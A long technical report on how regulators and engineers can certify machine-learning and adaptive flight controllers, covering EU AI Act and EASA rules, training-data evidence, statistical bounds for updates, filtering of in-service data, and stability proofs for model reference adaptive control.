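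Article 15(4) deals with the same problem in systems that continue to learn. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Suppose a network recommends which aircraft parts mechanics should inspect, and learns from what they find. If it wrongly treats one type of part as reliable, mechanics will rarely inspect that part, and the network will receive few records that could correct the mistake, even if every record is accurate. The provider could counter this by having mechanics also inspect some parts chosen at random.

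Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

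This puts into law the idea of approving an update rule together with its limits. For the fuel gauge, the provider might document the permitted range of *w*, the largest error that range allows, and the sensor behaviour it assumes. A statement that the gauge "will improve with experience" would give an assessor almost nothing to check. Article 43(4) does not specify how narrow the predetermined range must be or what proof the provider needs. Medical regulators have a comparable instrument, the predetermined change control plan.

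Parliament and the Council postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) gives the new dates from the political agreement. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products such as lifts and toys apply from 2 August 2028.

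Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Articles 10 and 15. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. Article 43 is in Section 5, so its allowance for predetermined changes does not carry over in the same way. Future aviation rules must therefore take account of the Act's requirement on feedback loops, but they will contain no matching permission for continued learning unless EASA chooses to write one.

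EASA has connected the Act's wording on bias with its ethics assessment. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the clause about outputs that influence inputs among the ethical objectives. For a controller that learns in flight, this feedback loop is also a direct safety problem, because the controller's commands change the aircraft's motion, which supplies its next training data.

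### Machinery, railways and road vehicles

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses learning more directly than the aviation rules do. It lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must take part in certifying these components, for example by examining the component type or assessing the manufacturer's full quality system.

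The regulation also restricts what learning may do. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, a press might stop when a camera detects a person nearby. If the system learns from needless stops, it may gradually let people come closer before it reacts. The manufacturer could permit that learning but fix a minimum distance within which the press always stops. The notified body could then focus on whether the limit is safe and whether the learning can bypass it.

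It is less clear whether a frozen network belongs in this category, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only components that change after sale, or any component that acquired its behaviour through training. The broader reading would require outside assessment for many more products, including some whose weights never change. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also clarified how that law and the Machinery Regulation interact, and according to Prompt Media this should avoid duplicate requirements.

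Older industrial standards are more discouraging. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ranks functions by safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Its 2010 edition marks artificial intelligence for fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards. EN 50128, the European railway software standard of 2011, does so from level 1. Neither standard bans these techniques, and IEC 61508 lets a developer use one after justifying it and agreeing it with the assessor. The entries predate modern deep learning, and neither describes a network that updates its own weights, but an assessor would probably still cite them against such a network.

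The clearest existing rule for road vehicles is UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to operate a management system for software updates and to determine whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. This suits retrained versions released as identifiable packages, but a network that adjusts itself a little on every journey would not produce such packages.

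Among newer automotive documents, BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the British publication of ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties that manufacturers can use to support a claim that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, but notes that external monitoring in the field can affect safety indirectly. This matters for updates because a manufacturer may rely on such monitoring to decide when to retrain.

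UN guidance on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, sorts the risks over a system's life into six categories. It lists data poisoning as a data risk and concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as an operational risk. Online learning makes poisoning more dangerous but is also one possible response to drift.

### Should online learning stay excluded?

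The aviation committee says it excludes online learning to limit risk. Aviation is only beginning to gain experience with frozen networks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal EASA approvals by the end of 2025. If authorities and manufacturers are still working out how to test a fixed model, it makes sense to settle that before they take on one that changes.

Excluding online learning also makes accidents easier to investigate. EASA's guidance calls for data recording so that operators can monitor a system and investigators can work out what it did. Investigators can replay the recorded inputs through the approved version of a frozen network. If the network had kept learning in service, they would also need its weights at the moment of the accident, or a complete record of the data and starting state needed to reconstruct them.

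The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves information security out of scope. This exclusion is easier to defend for a frozen model, whose developer can protect and inspect the training data before approval, than for a model that accepts new training data wherever it operates. In many applications, a retrained update can provide most of the benefit of learning in operation. If runway images change with the seasons, for example, a manufacturer can collect new images, train another version and check it before installation.

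This alternative fails when the system has to adapt immediately. No manufacturer could retrain and approve a new controller after a stabilator jams and before the aircraft lands. A general exclusion of online learning prevents an applicant from arguing under the guidance that it is the best solution to such failures, although the NF-15B flights do not show that it is, especially given the roll oscillations.

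A frozen model can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose the gauge's sensor ages and the true level becomes 5.04*s*. A gauge frozen at *w* = 4.96 is then off by 0.8 at a signal of 10, which exceeds its 0.5 limit. A gauge allowed to adapt *w* between 4.95 and 5.05 can move to 5.04 and read correctly, but at its worst permitted setting, 4.95, it would be off by 0.9. An inspector who considers only the worst case would slightly prefer the frozen gauge, while one with good evidence that the learning works would choose the adaptive one. The choice depends largely on the strength of that evidence, and the authorities have so far had little reason to specify what it should contain.

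EASA and the FAA both adjust their demands to the harm a failure could cause, yet the exclusion of learning in service applies at every assurance level. A level D function that learns within fixed limits and only advises the crew may pose less risk than a frozen network at level C. The exclusion seems justified on present evidence for functions at level A or B, since EASA does not yet accept even frozen networks there, but it is harder to defend for low-risk advice. A trial could provide the missing experience without exposing anyone to the changing model, by letting a network learn in service while the crew sees only the output of a frozen copy.

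The aviation entries for retrained updates in the table below follow from the ordinary rules on design changes, because the machine-learning documents focus on initial approval.

| Regime | Frozen model | Retrained update | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Supervised learning up to level C; unsupervised only at level D | Needs approval as a design change, with new evidence for the affected parts | Outside the guidance |
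| FAA | Case by case, starting with low-risk functions | Needs approval as a design change | Outside the focus of initial approvals; no specific method |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Supervised learning up to level C | Developer repeats the affected activities | Excluded from the first issue |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Allowed after conformity assessment | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Allowed; provider must control feedback loops and determine changes in advance, or face a new assessment if they are substantial |
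| EU Machinery Regulation (safety components) | Third-party assessment if "self-evolving" includes trained models | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Allowed within limits set in the risk assessment; third-party assessment required |
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | No specific provision for neural networks | Impact analysis and renewed verification | No direct provision; the nearest techniques are "not recommended" from level 2 |

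## Evidence that the training data are correct and sufficient

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2 of the concept paper) is the most detailed public account of what an applicant must show about training data. It requires the applicant to confirm that the system cannot learn online, but its data requirements are still a useful starting point for adaptive systems. An assessor could ask the same questions about records that arrive in service, although most of them are much harder to answer for those records.

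### From operating conditions to data requirements

Under Objective DA-03, the applicant first defines the operational design domain by listing the parameters that describe the operating conditions and giving a range for each. For the fuel gauge, the parameters might be the sensor signal, the fuel temperature and the aircraft's pitch angle. The range for one parameter may depend on the value of another. Some parameters, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image, describe the sensor itself. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the list.

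Under Objective DA-04, the applicant must set data quality requirements. It must state how accurate the data have to be, where they may come from, how annotators will label them, and how it will trace them and protect them from corruption. It must also state how completely the data should cover the domain and how independent the test records must be. EASA expects a timeliness requirement as well, to give confidence that the data apply to the period when the system will operate.

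Some of these requirements follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the gauge may never be off by more than 0.5, and the instrument that supplies the labels may be off by 0.2. A reading that differs from its label by 0.3 could then differ from the true level by 0.5. The applicant therefore has to fail any reading more than 0.3 from its label. If the instrument could be off by 0.5, the network would have to match every label exactly.

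### Collection and labelling

Next, the applicant collects records from identified sources, labels them and documents every later step, such as converting units or filling in missing values. EASA wants each operation to be reproducible and the finished data set to be clearly traceable to its original source. The applicant must also keep the data sets, and the tools that transformed them, under version control.

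EASA lists several ways errors can enter the training data. A developer may take all the data from one source, use different cameras in development and in service, or delete unusual but correct records. EASA asks for special attention to labelling errors.

Having two people label each record can help a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. If each independently gets 2 per cent of yes-or-no labels wrong, both will be wrong on 0.04 per cent of records. If both follow the same unclear instruction, they could both be wrong on close to 2 per cent.

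Labelling is much easier when a network imitates an existing calculation. The original calculation can label as many records as the developer wants, although the network will also copy its mistakes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network replaced an algorithm that needed more computing power. The company gave the FAA a white paper describing the data sets, how it had collected and curated them, and how it had trained the network, including the tools and parameters it chose. For networks of this kind, EASA would accept test data taken entirely from a high-fidelity model.

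### Keeping the test records separate

Under Objective DM-06, the developer divides the records into three sets. The developer adjusts the weights on the training set, compares versions and settings on the validation set, and keeps the test set for the final measurement. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any record with the other two, though EASA might relax this for low-risk functions. If a poor test result leads the developer to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be independent, and the developer may need a new one.

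Different records can be almost identical. A camera that films 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, perhaps from half a dozen approaches to one runway. If the developer splits these frames at random, neighbouring frames will end up in both the training and test sets, and the network will score well on images very like those it learned from. It is safer to keep all the frames from a given flight or airport in the same set.

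Software can help find such duplicates. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the two-year MLEAP project, includes trials of Cleanlab, a tool that displays near-duplicates and outliers in a set of images.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers the operational design domain, and representative if it contains conditions in the right proportions. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into cells, and counting the records in each cell.

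Dividing each parameter into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells for three parameters but 10 billion for ten, far more than anyone could fill. For evaluating the trained model, EASA sets the more practical target of covering all pairs of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 cells, so the developer needs records in only 4,500 cells. A network could pass this check and still fail when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet runway and snow beside it.

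Representativeness is fairly easy to check for a single quantity such as altitude or time of day. Standard statistical tests, including the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, compare its distribution in the data with the one expected in service. But no list of quantities fully describes an image. A 2020 joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight, discusses a different approach, in which a separate program estimates the probability that a data set comes from the expected distribution. The applicant shows, without needing labels, that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data.

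Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Suppose one approach in 1,000 takes place in fog. A representative set of 10,000 approaches would contain about ten in fog, too few for training or testing. If the developer adds 990 more foggy approaches, fog makes up 9 per cent of the set. A network that fails on 0.1 per cent of clear approaches and 2 per cent of foggy ones would have a failure rate of 0.27 per cent on the enlarged set, but only 0.10 per cent in service. The developer can correct the figure by weighting the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share in service, if that share is known.

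The MLEAP partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They reviewed over 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. They tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation data, which included collision-avoidance tables for drones, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic control speech.

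| Measure | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Projects records with many values onto two or three dimensions, so that gaps and clusters become visible | A gap may be a missing condition or an impossible one |
| Graph-based analysis | Searches combinations of features for those with too few records | Suits only data with few features |
| Entropy-based analysis | Measures how complex each record or group is, to find groups that may need more examples | Complexity is only an indirect sign of missing data |
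| Sample similarity | Compares two data sets, such as training and test | Both sets may lack the same condition |
| Neuron coverage | Measures how much of the trained network the data activate | Retraining can change the result even if the data stay the same |

These measures gave useful information about tables and images, but the speech experiments produced little of value. No method could separate the factors the team had identified. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* project describes the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and says that experts must analyse it rigorously. The basic difficulty, according to the final report, is that measuring completeness objectively requires already knowing the full extent and distribution of whatever the data are supposed to cover, and a developer who knew that would have much less need for machine learning.

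### What a generalisation bound promises

Objective LM-04 asks the applicant for a mathematical guarantee as well, in the form of "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap *G* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound has the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability, over the random selection of training data, that the guarantee fails. If many developers each collected a data set of the same size at random from the conditions of use, the gap would stay below ε for all but a fraction δ of them.

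The classical bound comes from work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. In EASA's version, with *n* training records and natural logarithms,

*G* < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of records that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a low-fuel warning switches on whenever the signal is below a threshold. Moving the threshold can produce either label for one record. With two records, no threshold gives a warning at the higher signal and none at the lower one, so *d* is 1. With *d* = 1, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the gap is less than 3.6 percentage points.

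The same formula is of little use for a large network. The MLEAP report gives the VC dimension of an ordinary layered network as roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with 100,000 weights and ten layers would then have a *d* of about a million. With a million training records, the bound on the gap is 83 percentage points, so a network with no training errors could still fail on most of its inputs in service. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take about 124 billion records.

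The bound is so loose because it covers every function the family could represent, including ones that training would never produce. The MLEAP report cites evidence that the functions networks learn may be far simpler than the most complex ones they could represent.

EASA concludes, drawing on its first report with Daedalean, that generalisation bounds for large models are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. The MLEAP team later computed some newer bounds, first for networks that classify pictures of clothing and then for the aviation cases. These bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relied on one might choose a worse network.

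Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, uses PAC-Bayes, another branch of the theory, to bound the average error of a majority vote among many models when small disturbances affect the input. Average error is easier to bound than worst-case error, but the bound is weaker evidence for safety because the average can be low even if one rare disturbance always causes a failure.

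A simpler alternative from EASA is to calculate the bound from test records not used in training. The bound then applies to only one finished model, so the flexibility of its model family no longer matters. With 10,000 test records, a standard inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. The drawback is that this method requires a large separate test set.

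All these guarantees assume that the records are independent, come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and have correct labels. Online learning breaks the first two assumptions in ordinary use, because consecutive records from one flight resemble one another and conditions may change.

### How many trials an update needs

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of failure per trial, *p*, is about 3/*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, an applicant therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. A target of one in a billion would require about three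 billion trials without a failure.

Wrong labels can easily limit such a test. If the two careful annotators from the earlier example labeled 30,000 records, about 12 labels would be wrong. A perfect network would appear to fail on those records, and engineers would have to investigate each one. A network that had learned the annotators' mistakes might agree with all the wrong labels and pass.

The result applies only to the version the applicant tested, so 30,000 successes by version 1 are not by themselves evidence about version 2. With weekly updates, the applicant would need 1.56 million trials a year. If the NF-15B's controller changed its weights at every opportunity, the applicant would need 2.4 million trials for each second of flight, so testing each version separately is impossible for online learning.

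### When earlier results can be reused

A developer who retrains a network every week does not necessarily need 30,000 new test records each time. Reusing the old test set takes only computing time, and is reasonable if the records still reflect current conditions and the developer has not used them to improve the network. However, testing more versions gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck, so the developer has to control the risk of error over the whole series.

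Comparing versions can also extend an old test result to a new version. Version 2 can fail where version 1 succeeded only if their outputs differ, so its failure rate cannot exceed version 1's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, so the applicant can use ordinary recordings from service. If the versions agree on 30,000 independent inputs, the disagreement rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Combined with the original test, this limits version 2's failure rate to 2 in 10,000 with at least 90 per cent confidence.

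This works best for updates that change very little. If an update is supposed to correct errors on 1 per cent of inputs, the two versions should disagree on at least that share of inputs, and the applicant has to label and examine those cases. This is still much less work than labelling every input.

A proof can serve a similar purpose. If the gauge's *w* increases from 4.96 to 4.97, its reading changes by at most 0.1 for signals up to 10, so the new version's error is at most the old limit plus 0.1.

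An applicant might also argue that its training method has proved reliable. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible and for an analysis of how much the result varies when some records or the random starting weights change. A record of successful updates adds a little to this evidence. If 50 updates have passed their tests, the same 3/*n* rule only shows that the chance of the next one failing is at most about 6 per cent, assuming the updates are independent and alike. A change in the incoming data could invalidate that assumption.

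EASA's rules for reusing a trained model are cautious. If the applicant moves the model to a different computer, EASA expects the evidence about training to stay the same, but the applicant must check the converted model again. According to EASA's MLEAP report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and treats a network adapted to particular hardware as a separate model that must go through every verification step. If the applicant uses the model at another airport, it needs data on the new conditions and must produce most of the learning evidence again. If the applicant only moves to a newer version of the training software, it can keep the data but must produce the learning evidence again.

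### Records that arrive in operation

A system that learns in service also needs labels. The NF-15B's controller derived them from its sensor readings, so they were only as accurate as the sensors. A fuel gauge could learn after each refuelling from the meter on the fuel truck. A runway detector might use recorded position data to work out where the runway was in each image. For air traffic control speech, someone usually has to listen to the recording and label it. Without a separate source of labels, the network can train only on its own output, which cannot correct its errors.

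The better labels tend to arrive later, after refuelling or after a person has checked the recording. That delay is harmless for monthly updates, but a controller that has to adapt before the aircraft lands can't use these labels.

Outliers are also hard to tell from real changes. Suppose a gauge that is normally accurate to 0.1 suddenly differs from the truck's meter by 1.0. The fuel may have been moving in the tank, the meter may be faulty, or the gauge's sensor may have aged. Engineers preparing data for a frozen model can investigate and then keep, limit or remove the record. A system that learns online needs a rule for making this decision without them.

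One possible rule is to wait until several records agree. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong at random, the chance that three in a row are wrong is one in a million. On the NF-15B, waiting for three measurements would take less than 0.04 seconds. But a miscalibrated meter repeats the same error, which would make the error look like a real change. A reading from a second truck's meter would be much better evidence than ten more readings from the first.

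A filter for incoming records could work as follows:

1. It verifies the format of the record, the identity of its source and a digital signature that reveals tampering.
2. It checks that every parameter lies within the operational design domain, and sends any other record to engineers.
3. It compares the label with a separate measurement, where there is one.
4. It compares the record with the approved version of the model and holds back large differences for review.
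5. It limits how many records come from each cell of the domain, so that hundreds of hours of cruise do not crowd out rare conditions.

The fourth step compares records with the approved version because comparing them with the latest version would allow slow corruption. Suppose the filter accepts labels within 0.5 of the gauge's current reading, and a faulty meter exceeds that reading by just under 0.5 each time. If the gauge learns each new value fully, ten updates can move it by almost 5. A fixed reference prevents this, and it is sometimes possible to prove a limit on the harm from poisoned records that pass the filter.

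A strict filter may also reject the data the system most needs. After a stabilator jams, the aircraft's measured response differs sharply from the approved model's prediction, as it also would if a sensor had failed. Rules based only on the size of the difference cannot distinguish the two cases. The controller would need other evidence, such as a direct measurement of the stabilator's position. Excluding unusual records also makes the conditions look cleaner and more consistent than they are.

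EASA's demand for traceability implies a log of all these decisions. For each record, the log would need the original input, the label and its source, the time, and the model version in use. It should also note whether anyone saw the network's output before supplying the label. The filter's decision and reason should be logged even for rejected records, because otherwise nobody could later discover that the filter had removed every foggy approach. At up to 80 updates per second, the NF-15B's controller could generate 288,000 entries an hour.

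### When a model influences its next training data

That last entry matters because a network's mistakes can become labels. One of MLEAP's aviation cases was a network that helps inspectors find dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent. If such a network missed 5 per cent of dents, and inspectors who relied on it failed to correct 60 per cent of those misses, 3 per cent of all dents would enter the maintenance records as undamaged surface.

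Now suppose the developer trains the next version only on these records. It learns the wrong labels and also misses 5 per cent of the correctly labelled dents. Its true miss rate is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0785, or about 7.9 per cent.

If inspectors behave the same way each time, the rate rises to 9.5 per cent in the third version and 10.4 per cent in the fourth, and eventually approaches 11.6 per cent. If they leave 90 per cent of misses uncorrected, the rate approaches 34 per cent.

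The calculation is illustrative and probably pessimistic in one respect, because a real network may not learn every wrong label and developers usually keep some older data. But it shows why ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. If the test records come from the same maintenance files, each version misses 5 per cent of the correctly labelled dents, so the measured performance stays the same while the true miss rate more than doubles.

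The operator could have inspectors examine a random sample of surfaces, without seeing the network's output, to detect the problem. A sample with 1,000 dents would be enough to clearly distinguish a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent. But if only one inspected area in 100 has a dent, inspectors would have to examine 100,000 areas to find that many. The operator could use the same sample to correct the training data, but would then need another for testing.

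This feedback is faster in a flight controller that learns. A blind inspection is also impossible, because no one can observe what the aircraft would have done at that moment under a different controller. Engineers can add small test movements to make the data more varied, but these also disturb the flight.

### Which data claims can be formal

The table separates what a program can check in the records from what someone still has to judge.

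| Claim | What a program can establish | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The values are valid | Every value has the right format and lies within its range | Whether a plausible value is true |
| The data cover the domain | Every cell, or every pair of parameters, has the required number of records | Whether the list includes all the parameters that matter |
| The origin is known | Each file matches its signature, and the log links it to a source | Whether the source was reliable |
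| The test set is separate | No record appears in both sets, and no flight contributes to both | Whether different flights are independent enough |
| The data are representative | The data do or do not fit a stated distribution, at a stated confidence level | Whether that distribution describes future use |
| The labels are correct | Two sources agree within a stated limit | Whether both share the same error |

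The formal checks are useful because they can cover millions of records and an applicant can repeat them automatically for every update. During online learning, the filter can run many of these checks on each record before the record affects the weights.

A forgotten parameter is harder to deal with. Suppose the gauge's sensor responds differently to a new type of fuel, but nobody included fuel type in the operational design domain. The data could fill every cell and pass every range check without containing any records of that fuel. For a frozen model, specialists review the list of parameters before approval and again if the model's use changes. When a system learns in service, its data may begin to reflect a condition that no specialist has considered.

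Assumptions are easier to check when they are stated as numbers. For example, if the applicant assumes that the truck's meter is never off by more than 0.2, mechanics can compare the meter with a calibrated instrument every month. If the meter fails a check, the operator can stop the learning and remove the records collected since the last successful check. The operator would also have to restore weights from before that date, so it needs to have kept them.

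## Stability proofs for controllers that learn in flight

A controller that adapts in flight changes before mechanics can check an instrument or engineers can review a record, so control engineers have studied the update rule itself. By the end of the 1970s, they could prove for several rules that the controlled system's motion stays bounded during learning under any bounded commands. These proofs are the oldest formal evidence about learning in service, and they require no data collected in advance.

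### Following a reference model

Many of these proofs concern model reference adaptive control. Designers write a reference model, which is a set of equations describing how the aircraft should respond to each command. The controller compares the aircraft's response with the model's and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. Wilkinson and colleagues class this as direct adaptive control, because the update sets the controller's parameters. An indirect controller first estimates properties of the aircraft, such as its aerodynamic coefficients, and calculates its parameters from those estimates.

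The simplest case has one quantity, *x*, which could be the pitch rate. A prime marks a rate of change, so the aircraft follows

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the control input and *a* is an unknown constant. If *a* is positive, any small *x* grows unless the controller opposes it. The reference model is

*x*ₘ′ = −*m·x*ₘ + *m·r*

where *r* is the pilot's command and the positive number *m* sets how quickly the response should reach it. The controller applies *u* = −*k·x* + *m·r*, and the gain *k* is the only thing it learns. The aircraft then follows *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *m·r*, which matches the model exactly when *k* equals the ideal gain *k*\* = *a* + *m*. The designers cannot set *k* to this value because they do not know *a*. Instead they define the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ and use the update rule

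*k*′ = *g·e·x*

The adaptation gain *g* sets how fast the controller learns. If *x* is positive and larger than the model's value, *k* rises and the controller opposes the motion more strongly.

### The proof

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, resembles stored energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and if it never increases, the system cannot run away. For this controller a suitable function is

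*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2*g*)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives *e*′ = −*m·e* − (*k* − *k*\*)*x*.
2. The rate of change of *V* is *V*′ = *e·e*′ + (*k* − *k*\*)*k*′/*g*.
3. Inserting *e*′ and the update rule gives *V*′ = −*m·e*² − (*k* − *k*\*)*x·e* + (*k* − *k*\*)*e·x*. The last two terms cancel, leaving *V*′ = −*m·e*².

This update rule is chosen because the cancellation removes the unknown *k*\* from the result. Since *V* never rises above its starting value, both the error and the gain stay bounded. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the total of *m·e*² over all time is finite. With bounded commands, the error cannot change arbitrarily fast, so it must approach zero for the total to stay finite.

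Suppose *a* = 1, *m* = 2 and *g* = 1, so the ideal gain is 3. If the controller starts with *k* = 0 and no error, *V* starts at 4.5, the error can never exceed 3, and *k* stays between 0 and 6. The total of *e*² is at most 2.25, so the error can exceed 0.5 for no more than nine seconds altogether.

The proof does not determine when those nine seconds occur. With no command and no motion, *k*′ is zero and the controller learns nothing, so the nine seconds could come after an hour of quiet flight. Jacklin considers this a weakness for certification, because a Lyapunov proof guarantees eventual stability but not the rate of learning. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a controller may have only a few seconds to learn something useful.

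Jacklin also objects that the proof depends on a mathematical description of the aircraft, and that if damage changes the description, nothing can be said about stability. That is too strong for this example, because the proof works for any constant *a*. If a jam suddenly raises *a* from 1 to 2, the ideal gain jumps from 3 to 4, and *V* jumps with it and then starts falling again. His objection is stronger when *a* keeps changing, because *V*′ then gains a term that can be positive. It also applies when damage changes the form of the equation, as when the locked stabilator on the NF-15B made pitch commands produce roll as well, which no value of *a* in a one-variable model describes.

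### Why good control does not show good learning

The proof shows that the error goes to zero, but *k* need not reach *k*\*. For example, the same aircraft might have *k* = 0 and no command when a gust sets *x* to 0.1. The equations keep (*k* − 1)² + *x*² constant, so *x* grows to about 1.0, ten times the original disturbance, before the controller has learned enough to reverse it. *x* then decays to zero, and learning stops with *k* at about 2.0. The aircraft is now stable and the error is zero, but if *k* stayed at 2, a command of 1 would produce a response of 2.

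A steady command of 1 would correct this gain, because the error would persist until *k* reached 3. A steady command is not enough when the controller learns two parameters. Suppose a jammed surface adds a constant push of 0.5, and the controller also learns an offset *c* to cancel it. The ideal values are *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.5. In steady flight at *x* = 1, the values *k* = 2 and *c* = 1.5 oppose the motion just as strongly, since both pairs add up to 3.5. The error is then zero, so learning stops. At *x* = 2, the ideal pair gives 6.5 but the learned pair gives only 5.5.

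The missing condition is persistent excitation, which means that the signals keep varying enough to distinguish the parameters' effects. Let the vector *φ* contain the quantities that multiply the learned parameters, here *x* and 1. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length *T* and a positive number *α* such that, over every window of length *T*, the integral of *φφ*ᵀ is at least *α* times the identity matrix. For these two parameters, the average of *x*² must exceed the square of the average of *x* by some fixed margin in every window. If *x* stays at 1, both values are 1 and the condition fails. If *x* spends half of each window at 1 and half at 2, the values are 2.5 and 2.25, so the condition holds and both parameters can converge to their ideal values.

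The more weights a unit has, the more varied its inputs must be. Jacklin notes that a unit with six weights needs at least six linearly independent input vectors, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Designers often make this harder to achieve by adding the square of one input or the product of two as further inputs. Two accelerometers on the same wing can also make it harder, because they may measure almost the same thing.

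Good tracking in flight tests is therefore weak evidence to a certification authority that a controller has learned the aircraft's behaviour. The controller may have learned only a combination of parameters that works for the manoeuvres flown so far.

### Noise, fast learning and switching learning off

In steady flight, sensor noise can also undo what a controller has learned. Jacklin and colleagues describe this problem in an algorithm that estimates the effect of the controls. Once control is good, the commands hardly change, so the algorithm relates tiny changes in command to random changes in measurement. Its estimate of the controls' effect then tends towards zero.

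Besides adding test movements, designers can use a dead band, which stops learning when the error is small. But the proof applies only while the update rule is running, because with learning off the terms in step 3 no longer cancel and *V* can rise. In the example, a controller that stopped learning at *k* = 0.9 would leave the aircraft slightly unstable until the error grew large enough to restart learning. An applicant would have to analyse the switching as part of the system, and Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that such fixes are very difficult to verify analytically.

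The proof also makes fast learning look better than it is. Raising *g* from 1 to 10 lowers the guaranteed limit on the error from 3 to about 0.95, and the equations set no upper limit on *g*. Jacklin reports that in practice, high adaptation gains often cause rapid oscillations in the error, especially when the sensors are noisy.

One reason for the discrepancy is that flight computers work in steps. If the computer updates *k* every 0.0125 seconds, as on the NF-15B, each step adds a small amount to *V* that the continuous proof leaves out. This addition outweighs the reduction from −*m·e*² once *g·x*² exceeds 2*m*/0.0125, which is 320 in the example, or once *x* exceeds about 5.7 with *g* = 10. The controller might still be stable above that value, but the proof no longer establishes it.

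### The Rohrs counterexample

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) described a more serious gap in the published stability proofs, sixteen years after an adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane. The proofs all assume that the designer knows the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between a control input and its effect. In the one-variable example it is one, because *u* changes *x*′ immediately. But in a real aircraft, actuators take time to move and the structure bends. Engineers leave the fastest of these effects out of their models and call them unmodelled dynamics.

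Rohrs and colleagues simulated a system that responds about as simply as the one above, but with a fast component that the controller's design ignores. This component is well damped and settles about fifteen times as quickly as the main response. A standard calculation shows that the system would be stable with a fixed feedback gain of up to about 17. The adaptive controller started with a gain of 0.65.

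| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability observed |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output appears to settle while the gain drifts, then unstable |
| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Output settles for a long time with an error, then unstable |

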